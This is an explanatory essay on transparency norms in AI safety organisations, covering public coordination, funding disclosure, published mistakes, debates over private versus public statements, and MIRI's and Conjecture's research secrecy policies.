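# Radical transparency in AI safety organisations: coordinating in public, publishing mistakes, and rewarding openness with funding

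## What the norm asks, and of whom

Under radical transparency, an organisation discloses information by default and needs a stated reason to keep something secret. Some people in AI safety want their own organisations to work this way. They ask organisations to coordinate in public, to disclose afterwards whatever had to stay private at the time, and to publish their mistakes and frank accounts of how projects went. They also ask funders to give more money to organisations that do so.

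An AI safety organisation is one whose stated purpose is to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence, such as a loss of human control over advanced systems or their use to build weapons. The term covers research nonprofits, outside testers of AI models, and policy and campaign groups. It does not include AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although they employ many safety researchers. Much of the trouble over disclosure arises when the two kinds of organisation deal with each other.

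### The field

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded one of the first AI safety organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. University groups followed, but most safety research now happens inside AI companies or at nonprofits. Nonprofits appeal to researchers partly because they offer more freedom to publish. In the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee recalls an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research let researchers avoid both that scrutiny and the slow pace of academic journals.

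Evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims. METR, a nonprofit, comes up most often, and the UK AI Security Institute does similar work inside the British government. Evaluators need the companies' cooperation to see anything the public cannot. Campaign groups don't need this access. PauseAI, for example, organises protests calling for companies to stop training more powerful models, and other groups draft bills or spend money on elections.

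The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong (the web forum where much of the field publishes), estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The numbers are one person's guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and they include some safety teams inside AI companies. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the historical figures, and suggested that the technical count might be 50 to 100% too low. Even if that count were doubled, the field would still be small enough for senior people to mostly know each other.

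The money in AI safety is more concentrated than the people. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million in 2025, about 70% of the year's listed total. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, came next with about $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million. These are best guesses from public information, and some grants appear twice. Coefficient Giving also funds causes other than AI, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving for the year above $1 billion. Manifund expects much larger sums in 2026, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

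Many of the funders and many of the people they fund have close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. According to Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and Longview.

People also move the other way. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, describes their careers. Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI. Wang interned at OpenAI, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and went back to OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. For people with careers like these, a colleague may be an outside reviewer two years later, or the reverse, and most weeks they have to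 work out what colleagues and outside reviewers may tell each other.

### Four practices

Different writers argued for the four practices separately, mostly in forum posts, and a reader can accept one without the rest.

Public coordination means agreeing on plans, positions or joint action where outsiders can see it happen. For example, three policy groups that want to back the same bill might post a draft and debate the wording in the comments, rather than settle it on a call and announce the result. A group that decided not to sign would publicly explain why. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) made a related demand of individuals, urging people who work at AI companies and privately prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) to say so openly.

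After-the-fact disclosure applies when coordination or funding has to be private, and means publishing its existence and content once the reason for secrecy has passed. Suppose the three groups met privately because a senator's office wanted its interest in the bill kept confidential until the vote. After the vote, they would publish that they met, who attended and what they agreed.

Some people want funding disclosed without delay. In *Sawyer's Shortform*, sawyer argued that nonprofits should show which grantmakers gave them how much and roughly when, and called a website without that information "a big red flag". A commenter in the same thread had asked all of their organisation's medium and large funders for permission and reported that the vast majority gave it, though some donors might object.

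Mistake pages and retrospectives deal with failure. A mistake page is a standing public list of an organisation's errors and the changes it made in response. For example, an evaluator might find that its scoring script had counted every timed-out task as a failure, so that two published reports understated what a model could do. On its mistake page, it would name the reports, correct the scores and describe the new check. A retrospective is a dated account of how a project or period went, with the reasons for what failed. A fellowship would write one to explain why it placed only four people in research jobs when it had aimed for thirty.

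Rewarding openness with funding is a task for funders, who are expected to favour open grantees. Suppose two teams with similar records each apply for $300,000, and one has published a candid account of a failed project. The funder counts that in the team's favour and adds $10,000 for a follow-up report. The economic reasoning is that an organisation that admits an error bears the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to others who avoid repeating it, so without some payment organisations will admit too few errors.

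*Some ideas for improving or reducing the costs of failure transparency* suggested paying grantees extra to follow up on their projects, along with conference panels on failed projects and committees to examine the larger ones. In *Should AI Safety Funders Require Governance Documentation?*, WillPearson (2025) wanted funders to ask for a written record of how a grantee chooses its work, handles safety concerns and resolves disagreements. WillPearson observed that application forms cover the research, the budget and the results, but none of this. With so few large funders, a change in one funder's form would reach a large part of the field.

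### Why "radical"

Radical transparency asks organisations to publish unless they can openly give a reason not to, whereas most organisations publish when they see a reason to. An organisation can comply while keeping half its research private, provided it says so and explains why, but not if it publishes nearly everything and leaves out its failed projects without saying so. One weakness of the norm is that stating the reason for a secret can reveal part of it. Another is that "this is sensitive" is easy to write, so a lot depends on whether anyone presses for a fuller explanation.

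Bridgewater Associates, the hedge fund that Ray Dalio founded, made the phrase "radical transparency" famous in business. It recorded most of its meetings and let staff listen to them. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld worked there before they founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. GiveWell extended the idea to the public by publishing the reasoning behind its recommendations and keeping a public page of its own mistakes. Coefficient Giving, now AI safety's largest funder, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

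The norm for AI safety organisations is separate from total research transparency, a proposal that AI companies open almost all their code, experiments and training methods to each other and to the public. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) welcomed that proposal in principle but called it "a very tall order".

### The general case and the general costs

The simplest argument for openness is that outsiders catch errors, and this field has fewer of the usual checks than most. Many of its researchers skip peer review because even the fastest conferences take about three months, as Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Transformer. Openness also helps outsiders decide whether to trust the field. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered the suspicion that warnings about AI are a scheme to enrich AI companies partly by pointing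 to worried researchers with no company ties, but that answer persuades only readers who can find out who pays whom. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* lists efforts to withhold research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among the habits that make the field appear to seek power. A third argument is that openness creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Ten people who each privately favour a pause may all stay silent for fear of standing alone, and ten private conversations with a trusted friend won't fix that. Finally, donors and the public, who bear the risk, can hold an organisation to a plan only if they have seen it.

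Openness also carries risks, mostly for whoever discloses. A published admission can reappear in a lawsuit, and an evaluator that describes what it saw inside a company may breach a confidentiality agreement. Opponents also quote what they find. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), an attack on the field by a group that campaigns against online censorship, based its case against METR on the past advocacy of open borders by METR's chief executive and on METR's work with the RAND Corporation, a research institute with heavy federal funding. METR could hardly have hidden either, so the episode shows that hostile readers exist but is weaker evidence that publishing mistakes would give them material. Staff privacy is also harder to protect here than in a large profession. An honest account of why a project failed often has to describe one person's decisions, and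 leaving out the name does little to hide who it was when, as Transformer describes it, colleagues are also friends, housemates and partners. Finally, some true information could cause harm if it spread, which people in the field call an infohazard. For example, an evaluator that explained exactly how it got a model to help with a pathogen would be giving readers instructions for doing the same.

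### To whom, when, and how much

How heavy these burdens are depends partly on who receives the disclosure, when they receive it, and how much it reveals.

The audience can be an organisation's own staff, a funder, a regulator, a circle of peers or everyone. Bridgewater shared extremely candid recordings with its employees, while GiveWell wrote for the public. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) is about AI companies, but its advice to ask whom a report is for and what decisions it might inform also applies to safety organisations, because a donor choosing between two charities needs a different document from a researcher trying to avoid a dead end.

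Delaying publication by a year may remove the legal or political reason for secrecy, but the information may then come out too late to change a vote or grant round.

A disclosure can contain the decision, the reasons for it, or the raw record. A funder that turns down an application can publish the refusal, explain that it doubted the team's plan, or release its reviewers' notes and scores. Each step gives readers more to check and exposes more people. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for disclosing much more than the verdict when the subject is loss of control over AI. A trusted inspector's signature is enough for a lift because engineers agree on how to test lifts. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, so an evaluator's judgment alone gives other scientists very little to work with.

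An organisation cannot always decide for itself how open to be. METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 after sending questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Cotra, who worked on the report, writes that METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to misalignment risk (the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend), that company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and that the companies could redact what they had shared as they saw fit. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all of the material. More colleagues could join the discussion only after the companies had finished redacting, and they raised many points that the small group had not considered and that an open discussion might have raised at the start.

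## The dispute over saying in public what is said in private

People in AI safety tell each other things that they leave out of their public statements. For years they have argued about whether to leave them out, mostly in forum posts and comments.

One round of the dispute began in late 2022 with *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. Rob, who worked at MIRI with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote it to pass on a point that Yudkowsky wanted to make widely. OpenAI had recently published its plan for preventing misalignment, which was to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan but praised OpenAI for having one and publishing it.

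They argued that a written plan puts a project's crucial assumptions in one place. Staff can then notice assumptions that conflict, and when new information overturns one, they can trace what else has to change. Outsiders can compare and criticise the plans, so companies end up competing a little to have the most sensible one. A company can leave the sensitive parts vague, such as its ideas about how to build AGI, and keep most of these benefits. Rob therefore challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one.

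The challenge to readers was to criticise OpenAI's plan before MIRI did. Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of writing up their own view, and they wanted to see whether other people would spot the same problems on their own.

### Sending drafts first

A reader asked why MIRI hadn't shown the companies a draft first, saying this would have been more polite and might have worked better. Another reader objected to making that a norm. After many interviews with people who post on LessWrong and the EA Forum (effective altruism's main discussion site), this reader believed the norm doubles or triples the burden of writing about an organisation. The reader added that it had already stopped people from saying important things on more than one occasion. Nobody in the thread offered a count, so the estimate rests on one person's interviews.

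Rob wanted people to have the option of sending a draft without ever feeling that they had to. Someone with a good question about MIRI may not know whom to email, or may dread the exchange that follows. If they send the post after publishing it, the organisation can still answer while people are reading. Rob also thought it was often better to make a mistake in public and let commenters correct it than to settle everything privately and publish a polished final version, because readers who see the reasoning can judge how far to trust the writer. Under heavy private review, each reviewer also nudges the text towards what everyone else supposedly thinks, and readers come away believing that a view is more widely held than it is. Rob called this "phantom updates".

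One critic thought MIRI was the wrong organisation to make this case. The critic argued that people in effective altruism take MIRI seriously whatever it writes, so permission to publish rough work would mostly help those who need it least, and that a flawed criticism from a famous group can silence less prominent people who disagree. The critic also pointed out that Rob was paid for this work, and said that contacting the companies would have taken little time, had a decent chance of adding something, and was something most readers couldn't do. Rob answered that newcomers copy what established people do, and guessed that more than half of regular EA Forum commenters could get real replies from company staff by sending a few emails.

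Rob then asked what a private exchange would have improved. The critic replied that it would be very surprising if Anthropic and DeepMind had done hardly any strategic thinking, though less surprising if they had no agreed view or no document setting one out. If they had done the thinking, the critic said, the post was somewhat misleading. A private exchange might also have turned up a written plan, which MIRI could have pointed readers to, or revealed that the companies were concentrating on near-term problems, which would also have been news. Rob offered to edit the post if the companies showed that MIRI was wrong, and said readers should then trust MIRI a little less.

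The critic was right about that one claim, because a writer can check by email whether a company has a plan. Similarly, if a writer plans to report that an evaluator spent only two days testing a model, the evaluator can correct the number in one line, and a wrong number would spread quickly. The case for asking first is much weaker for opinions about something already public. A writer who argues that the evaluator's published method misses slow-developing failures has little to learn by asking first, and the evaluator's lawyers may delay the piece by a month. Checking facts with the organisation before publication and sending it the arguments afterwards would give both people most of what they wanted, although even a factual query warns the organisation that criticism is coming.

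### The charge of lying

Rob's post was about what companies should publish. *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy*, a 2023 post by Gabriel Alfour and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, is about what safety people say about their own beliefs. It describes a pattern the two had met in conversations with researchers, investors and politicians. Someone thinks it would be best if progress towards AGI stopped, but also thinks this is infeasible, so they campaign for something milder and, to stay credible, don't mention that they would prefer a stop. People call this playing an "inside game", which means gaining influence within companies and governments by being careful about what you say.

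The charge of lying has four premises:

1. Many people in AI safety privately believe that a saner world would already have stopped, and that carrying on brings a more than 10% chance that everyone dies.
2. In public they speak much more loudly for milder measures.
3. Listeners predictably conclude that the field thinks companies have an acceptable way to carry on.
4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying, whatever the intention.

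Leahy and Gabe concluded from this that the people in question were lying. They had in mind the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company commits in advance to add safeguards or pause when its models reach certain dangerous abilities. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR, had called such policies a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe complained that this phrase made a moratorium sound extreme, and that AI companies then used it against anyone who asked for a moratorium.

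Leahy and Gabe also argued that each person who keeps quiet makes those who speak look like a small minority, which makes it harder for the next person to speak. This silence makes the position seem unsayable, so people stay silent. "YOU ARE the Overton window," they wrote, referring to the range of opinions that respectable people can voice. They proposed that ARC and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) first say in a press release that a sane world would stop. Safety staff at the companies would repeat it, then company leaders who agreed, and after that they could all coordinate openly on a plan. Leahy and Gabe accepted that those who spoke first would lose influence in the short term.

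### Is tactful silence a lie?

The definition in the fourth premise drew the most direct objections. One commenter takes iron supplements once a week and rarely mentions it, so most acquaintances presumably believe something false, but nobody would call that lying. The commenter cited the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Acquaintances have no reason to expect to hear about supplements, but a legislator who asks an adviser about the dangers of AI expects to hear the one that worries the adviser most. The example therefore shows that the definition is too broad, but it does not clear the advisers of lying.

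On the EA Forum, where Leahy and Gabe also published the piece, a reader compared the case to the minimum wage. The reader argued that someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, unless they are dishonest elsewhere about preferring $20. Someone else replied that this was pedantry about wording, and that the forum had given the most upvotes to a complaint about style while few people engaged with the substance. But the first reader concedes a fair amount to Leahy and Gabe by making an exception for dishonesty about the $20 preference. So does a commenter on LessWrong who suggested that organisations should state both what they would ideally want and what they are currently pushing for.

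Another commenter, who had interviewed policy staff while helping to evaluate a grant, described how the inside game works in practice. Many of the staff sincerely argue that advanced AI should be regulated because it could help someone build a biological weapon. The commenter guessed that they are more worried about AI systems taking over, but they leave that out because it sounds like science fiction. The commenter wouldn't call this a lie, since politicians and advocates leave things out all the time, but would if the staff were asked directly about a takeover and understated their fear.

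A third commenter cited a Senate hearing at which Senator Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered "I don't know", called it a really difficult question, and went on to recommend outside tests and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. The commenter thought this was a poor summary of what Matheny really believed, and that Matheny had a reputation for being more candid than most. Someone else thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. The accusation depends on a guess about Matheny's private beliefs, so the exchange is weak evidence of dishonesty. It is better evidence that a direct question doesn't reliably produce a clear answer, even from someone known for openness.

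Leahy and Gabe had also named Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, as "the loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said catastrophic risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and would probably need clearer evidence of risk. The first premise was therefore too simple, at least in his case.

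### Why advisers prefer private persuasion

The commenter who had interviewed policy staff also reported why they worry about newcomers who speak freely. Some young enthusiasts meet congressional staff and propose, say, a licensing system for AI, without knowing which factions in Congress matter or what could pass. The staffers are polite but don't take them seriously. When an experienced group brings a very similar proposal six months later, the staffers associate the idea with people who wasted their time. Policy staff call this "poisoning the well". The commenter thought the effect was real, because people in government have little time to read and often judge an idea by who supports it.

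This is a decent argument for training people before they lobby, but a weaker one for everyone leaving out the same belief. The evidence that candour harms a competent adviser was one second-hand story about someone in Washington who lost standing after admitting to worrying about an AI takeover. The commenter suspected that fear of spoiling things for everyone was pushing the whole group towards the same cautious message, and that this kept the range of acceptable opinion from changing. A takeover would be much easier to mention if fifty people from well-known institutions openly put the risk of extinction above 10%. One person the commenter interviewed had reached the opposite conclusion to their colleagues, and wanted a new advocacy group to avoid matching its message to anyone else's.

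### Ten organisations that favour a pause

A small example shows how the coordination argument works. Suppose ten organisations all favour a pause, but each wrongly believes that only two of the others do. Each would publicly call for a pause if it expected at least five others to join, because officials can ignore three signatures more easily than six. Since each expects only two, all ten stay quiet, which seems to confirm their belief that few others favour a pause.

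Now organisation A phones the other nine, one at a time, and learns that they all agree, which corrects A's own mistake. But organisation B has learned only about A, so B now counts at most three others, which is still short of five. A can work this out, so it expects B and the rest to stay quiet, and stays quiet too. Even if every pair talks, which takes 45 calls, all ten can still stay quiet. They then all know the true number, but A doesn't know what B heard from C and may still assume that B counts only three.

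One joint call would fix this. If all ten organisations hear each other's views on the call, each knows that the others know, and they can choose a date to publish. A trusted go-between could also collect signatures and release them only if at least six organisations sign, so that none risks standing alone. Both arrangements are private until the last step, so the common-knowledge argument is a stronger objection to a series of one-to-one talks than to privacy.

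However, private calls don't help people who weren't on them. A senator's aide looking for organisations that favour a pause still finds none, and so does an eleventh organisation deciding whether to speak. A public statement reaches both, but a single one may not prompt others to speak. If A publishes alone, each of the others can now count three companions at most. At least three organisations would have to publish first, at their own risk, before any of the rest could count to five.

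The result is different if each organisation waits until it has seen a certain number of others speak, and that number varies. Suppose A needs to see none, B needs one, C needs two, and so on up to J, which needs nine. After A speaks, B does too, then C, and eventually all ten have spoken. But if B needs two instead of one, only A speaks, because C needs two as well. An organisation deciding whether to go first doesn't know the others' numbers, so it can't tell whether they will follow or whether it will embarrass itself by speaking alone.

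The example also assumes that all ten want the same thing. One of the commenters on Leahy and Gabe doubted that real organisations do, and gave rough personal estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe under different policies:

| Policy | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate, with no policy assumed | 35% |
| A US executive order in 2024 pausing the training of larger models | 25% |
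| A good regulator, set up by law in 2024, enforcing something like responsible scaling policies | 5% |
| A strong international pause of ten years or more on all AI progress, starting with chips | 3% |

The commenter said the numbers were "not well considered". The numbers also reflect more than the policies, since a world able to agree on an international pause is probably doing other things right. Still, someone with these estimates would much rather have the regulator than the simple pause, and could leave that pause out of a public statement without hiding anything. Another commenter would press a magic button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years, yet thought a generic pause imposed by governments would be bad policy. This commenter drew a comparison with climate change, saying it helped when scientists said warming was a real danger and hurt when people pressured them to endorse shrinking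 the economy.

If the ten organisations published their positions, they might discover that they agree about the danger but favour four different versions of a pause. They would be better off knowing this, but their joint letter would be weaker. Leahy and Gabe's plan works better for a short, widely shared belief, such as that the risk of extinction is above 10%, than for a particular policy.

### How the field looks from outside

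In July 2024 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave a different reason for openness. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* lists withholding research among the habits that increase the field's power, along with raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, and preferring to hire and fund people who share its worries. Ngo called this "structurally power-seeking" and said it implied nothing about selfishness. But outsiders can't easily check motives when a sincere group and a self-serving one would do the same things, so the wider world resists groups that seem to be gathering power, whatever reasons they give. He expected this resistance to become more serious as AI became more important and people with more experience of power struggles joined in.

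Ngo concluded that the field should put more weight on legitimacy, by informing the public and by building mechanisms that stop power from concentrating. He also wanted it to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. In a later addition he warned against believing that it is your job to ensure that things go well. People who believe this will try to control others in case they spoil the plan, and will tighten that control when it provokes resistance.

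Several readers objected to hearing this from an employee of OpenAI, a company seeking far more power than the people trying to restrain it. Ngo answered that the public already expects companies to seek power and distrusts them for it. Others doubted that the field sought power more than older campaigns such as the environmental movement. Ngo offered no measurements, but argued that AI safety has a stronger sense of urgency than most causes, focuses more on elites and reasons more from consequences.

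Unlike the dispute about lying, the argument also applies when nobody has been deceived. If three groups agree on a joint position in a private call and then announce it truthfully, they may still look to an outsider like a small circle that decides things among friends.

### The public in 2026

Ngo's prediction of backlash held up well. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes the announcement. Coxon complained that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press to "sound sensible", and added, "I hear the same people express fear privately". This is one person's testimony, and it concerns AI companies, where commercial pressure gives people more reasons to be careful. But Leahy and Gabe had made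 the same complaint three years earlier.

Some people dismissed the resignation as a publicity stunt. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that within days, accounts on X were accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign for left-wing or globalist causes, or on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston traced much of the promotion of these accusations to industry insiders and political groups, but accepted that many well-funded organisations are trying to spread warnings about AI. This fits Ngo's claim that resistance comes regardless of motive. It is less encouraging for the remedy, since Coxon had spoken as publicly as anyone could. Greater openness about funding would address honest suspicion, but it would do little about opponents who benefit from sustaining it.

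A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* thought that Ngo had missed a larger obstacle. The reviewer argued that in the United States, any politically prominent issue becomes partisan unless the electoral system changes. AI safety needs public attention to get laws passed, but that attention also splits the public along party lines. On this view, a pause that both parties might have considered quietly could become one party's cause once organisations campaign for it.

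garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, disputes the second half of this. When an issue is popular, garrison argues, a partisan who takes it up gains from it and doesn't make it less popular. President Trump backed down on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, right-wing users wrote that they disliked Sanders and agreed anyway. A few chosen examples can't settle how often this happens, and garrison limits the claim to issues with the prominence and popularity that regulating AI companies now has. The claim would have been harder to defend when Leahy and Gabe were writing.

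Katja Grace, a researcher who wants the public to understand the costs of unchecked AI development, met a more general reluctance among colleagues. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) reports that some of them treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that one could awaken, with unpredictable results. Grace thinks involving the public isn't very dangerous. This is easier to accept if, as Grace also thinks, regulating AI too little would be vastly worse than regulating it too much, and a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to forget about it for good, since anything so valuable would attract people back. A frightened public that demanded too much would then do limited harm. These opinions are less reassuring about a public that demands the wrong thing, such as rules that hamper careful companies and leave reckless ones alone, although Grace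 expects that badly aimed rules would very often slow AI down as well.

Campaigners also need something to ask for once people agree with them. *robo's Shortform* (robo, 2024) argued that the field had spent a decade researching how to build AI safely, and was unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation. The next surprise might be 40% of people realising that AI could take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population is losing their jobs each month. Almost nobody on LessWrong was writing about what governments should do then. Leahy and Gabe had put public statements first and the shared plan near the end. Organisations that follow that order could win the public's attention before they have agreed on how to use it.

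## Research kept private by default: MIRI and Conjecture

The strongest argument against radical transparency is that a research result that helps one team make AI safer may help another make it more powerful, and nobody can take it back after publication. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018. In 2022, Leahy published strict rules for keeping Conjecture's research secret, a year before he accused much of the field of hiding its beliefs.

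Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, called MIRI's policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI was the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

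### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI was working on what Soares called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. In 1700 the best mathematicians were as confused about infinity as a ten-year-old who wonders how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, but later mathematicians developed clearer concepts that students can now learn. Soares thought people were similarly confused about what it would mean to aim a powerful AI at a goal. In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks.

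Soares gave two comparisons to show how hard it is to predict where this kind of insight will lead. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and lower bound for every number in a calculation, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster, and MIRI would want to give everyone a safety discovery like that. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. A safety discovery like probability theory could speed up dangerous AI, and researchers might need many years to find that out.

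Soares accepted that this argument was weaker if AGI was close, because companies would then build it with existing methods before MIRI's ideas could make much difference. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was very close.

Another reason was that worrying about publication made it harder to think. MIRI researchers, including Soares, noticed that they flinched away from ideas that might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues at once and assess its danger later, if they wanted to publish it. This is an advantage if the reports are right, but a retreat also removes email and visitors, and Soares didn't describe any attempt to separate the effects of their absence from the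 effect of secrecy.

Soares also thought that half-finished work was of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. But Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work, so the example is also a good argument for letting outsiders read the notes.

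MIRI expected its secrecy to cause problems. Soares predicted that it would have more trouble hiring and assessing researchers, get less feedback, and find it harder to raise money because donors couldn't see the work. Researchers elsewhere would miss out on useful ideas, and some might spend time rediscovering them.

### What came of it

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left.

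This was a candid admission, but without the technical work, other researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right, how to avoid the same mistake, or whether an outside critic would have found a fatal flaw in 2018. Ambitious research done openly often fails too, so the failure by itself is weak evidence against secrecy.

MIRI had less trouble raising money than Soares had feared, although some donors did rate secretive organisations lower. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, and chose not to hold a winter fundraiser. One large funder can keep a secretive organisation going even if its secrecy puts off smaller donors, who are less likely to get a private briefing.

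In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, Malo, MIRI's new chief executive, announced a bigger change, putting policy and public communication ahead of research. Malo wrote that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", while politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Malo also called candid communication a good default.

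MIRI had accepted the drawbacks of secrecy because it expected faster research in return. By its own account the research didn't succeed, though Malo didn't blame secrecy for the lack of progress. Secrecy may still have been worthwhile if it kept a dangerous idea from spreading, but nobody outside MIRI can check whether there was such an idea.

### Working under secrecy

MIRI's secrecy had begun before the announcement. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, described it in 2021 in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (CFAR was a closely connected group that ran workshops on reasoning). MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that they were on one. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also wanted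 to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, but people discouraged her because they thought seriously discussing the question would make AI arrive sooner.

Taylor linked this atmosphere to a severe mental health crisis in 2017. A psychiatrist who commented on the post mainly blamed a social circle outside MIRI. Soares replied that Taylor was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them", but thought she had misunderstood some of their conversations. His examples were about MIRI's plans, and he didn't dispute the rule against asking colleagues about their work.

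Some readers defended the rule. One pointed out that people with government security clearances routinely work under similar restrictions. Someone in the thread replied that MIRI's rule hid only who was on a secret project, and that knowing that would tell a rival almost nothing about AI. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying what it was, which would have protected the research just as well and made it easier for colleagues to talk.

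### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture did let its staff say that. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which the company published in 2022, covers discoveries that could speed up AGI, such as code or a theory that makes neural networks train faster. Staff must also hide the fact that Conjecture is using a published technique for faster training, or is even interested in one, since this could draw attention to it. Every project belongs to one of three levels:

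| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Every project member and the "infohazard coordinator" agree to make it private |
| Private | Chosen groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Every project member agrees, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

Suppose a researcher studying how models store facts finds a trick that halves training time. The researcher asks the coordinator, Leahy, to make the work a secret project. Leahy must accept unless he can give a good reason to refuse. He and the project's leader identify what the secret covers, where it is already written down, who knows it and who should know it. They put the names in an access document, along with anything project members may mention more widely, and move existing notes to a restricted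 folder. After that, members discuss the work aloud rather than in writing whenever they can.

A member who wants to bring in a colleague asks the project's leader and then tells everyone on the list. Leahy settles any objections, and can veto the newcomer even if nobody objects. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job, while honest mistakes are treated more leniently. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate, unless he is the suspect, in which case Gabe decides.

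Conjecture justified the short lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that they all do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. That chance is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. With five people at 95%, it is 77%. The calculation assumes that people slip up independently, but the case for telling fewer people doesn't depend on the exact figures.

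These rules make it much easier to keep information secret than to release it. One person can ask for secrecy and will normally get it, but every member can block a release. If six members each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is 53%, and they still have to persuade the outsiders. One reader noticed that a secret therefore becomes harder to relax as more people learn it. Another, from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, warned that waiting for outside advisers could take months instead of days, and suggested giving them a month to answer. This reader also worried that Leahy would be the only person who knew everything, and so would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with.

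Conjecture's policy is less clear about honesty than about access. Staff who are asked directly should admit that they follow a policy of hiding some things, and explain why. But the advice attached to the policy is to avoid any hint that infohazards exist most of the time, and to talk about other work. An outsider who doesn't know what to ask could conclude that Conjecture had no secrets.

### Researchers who can't see each other's work

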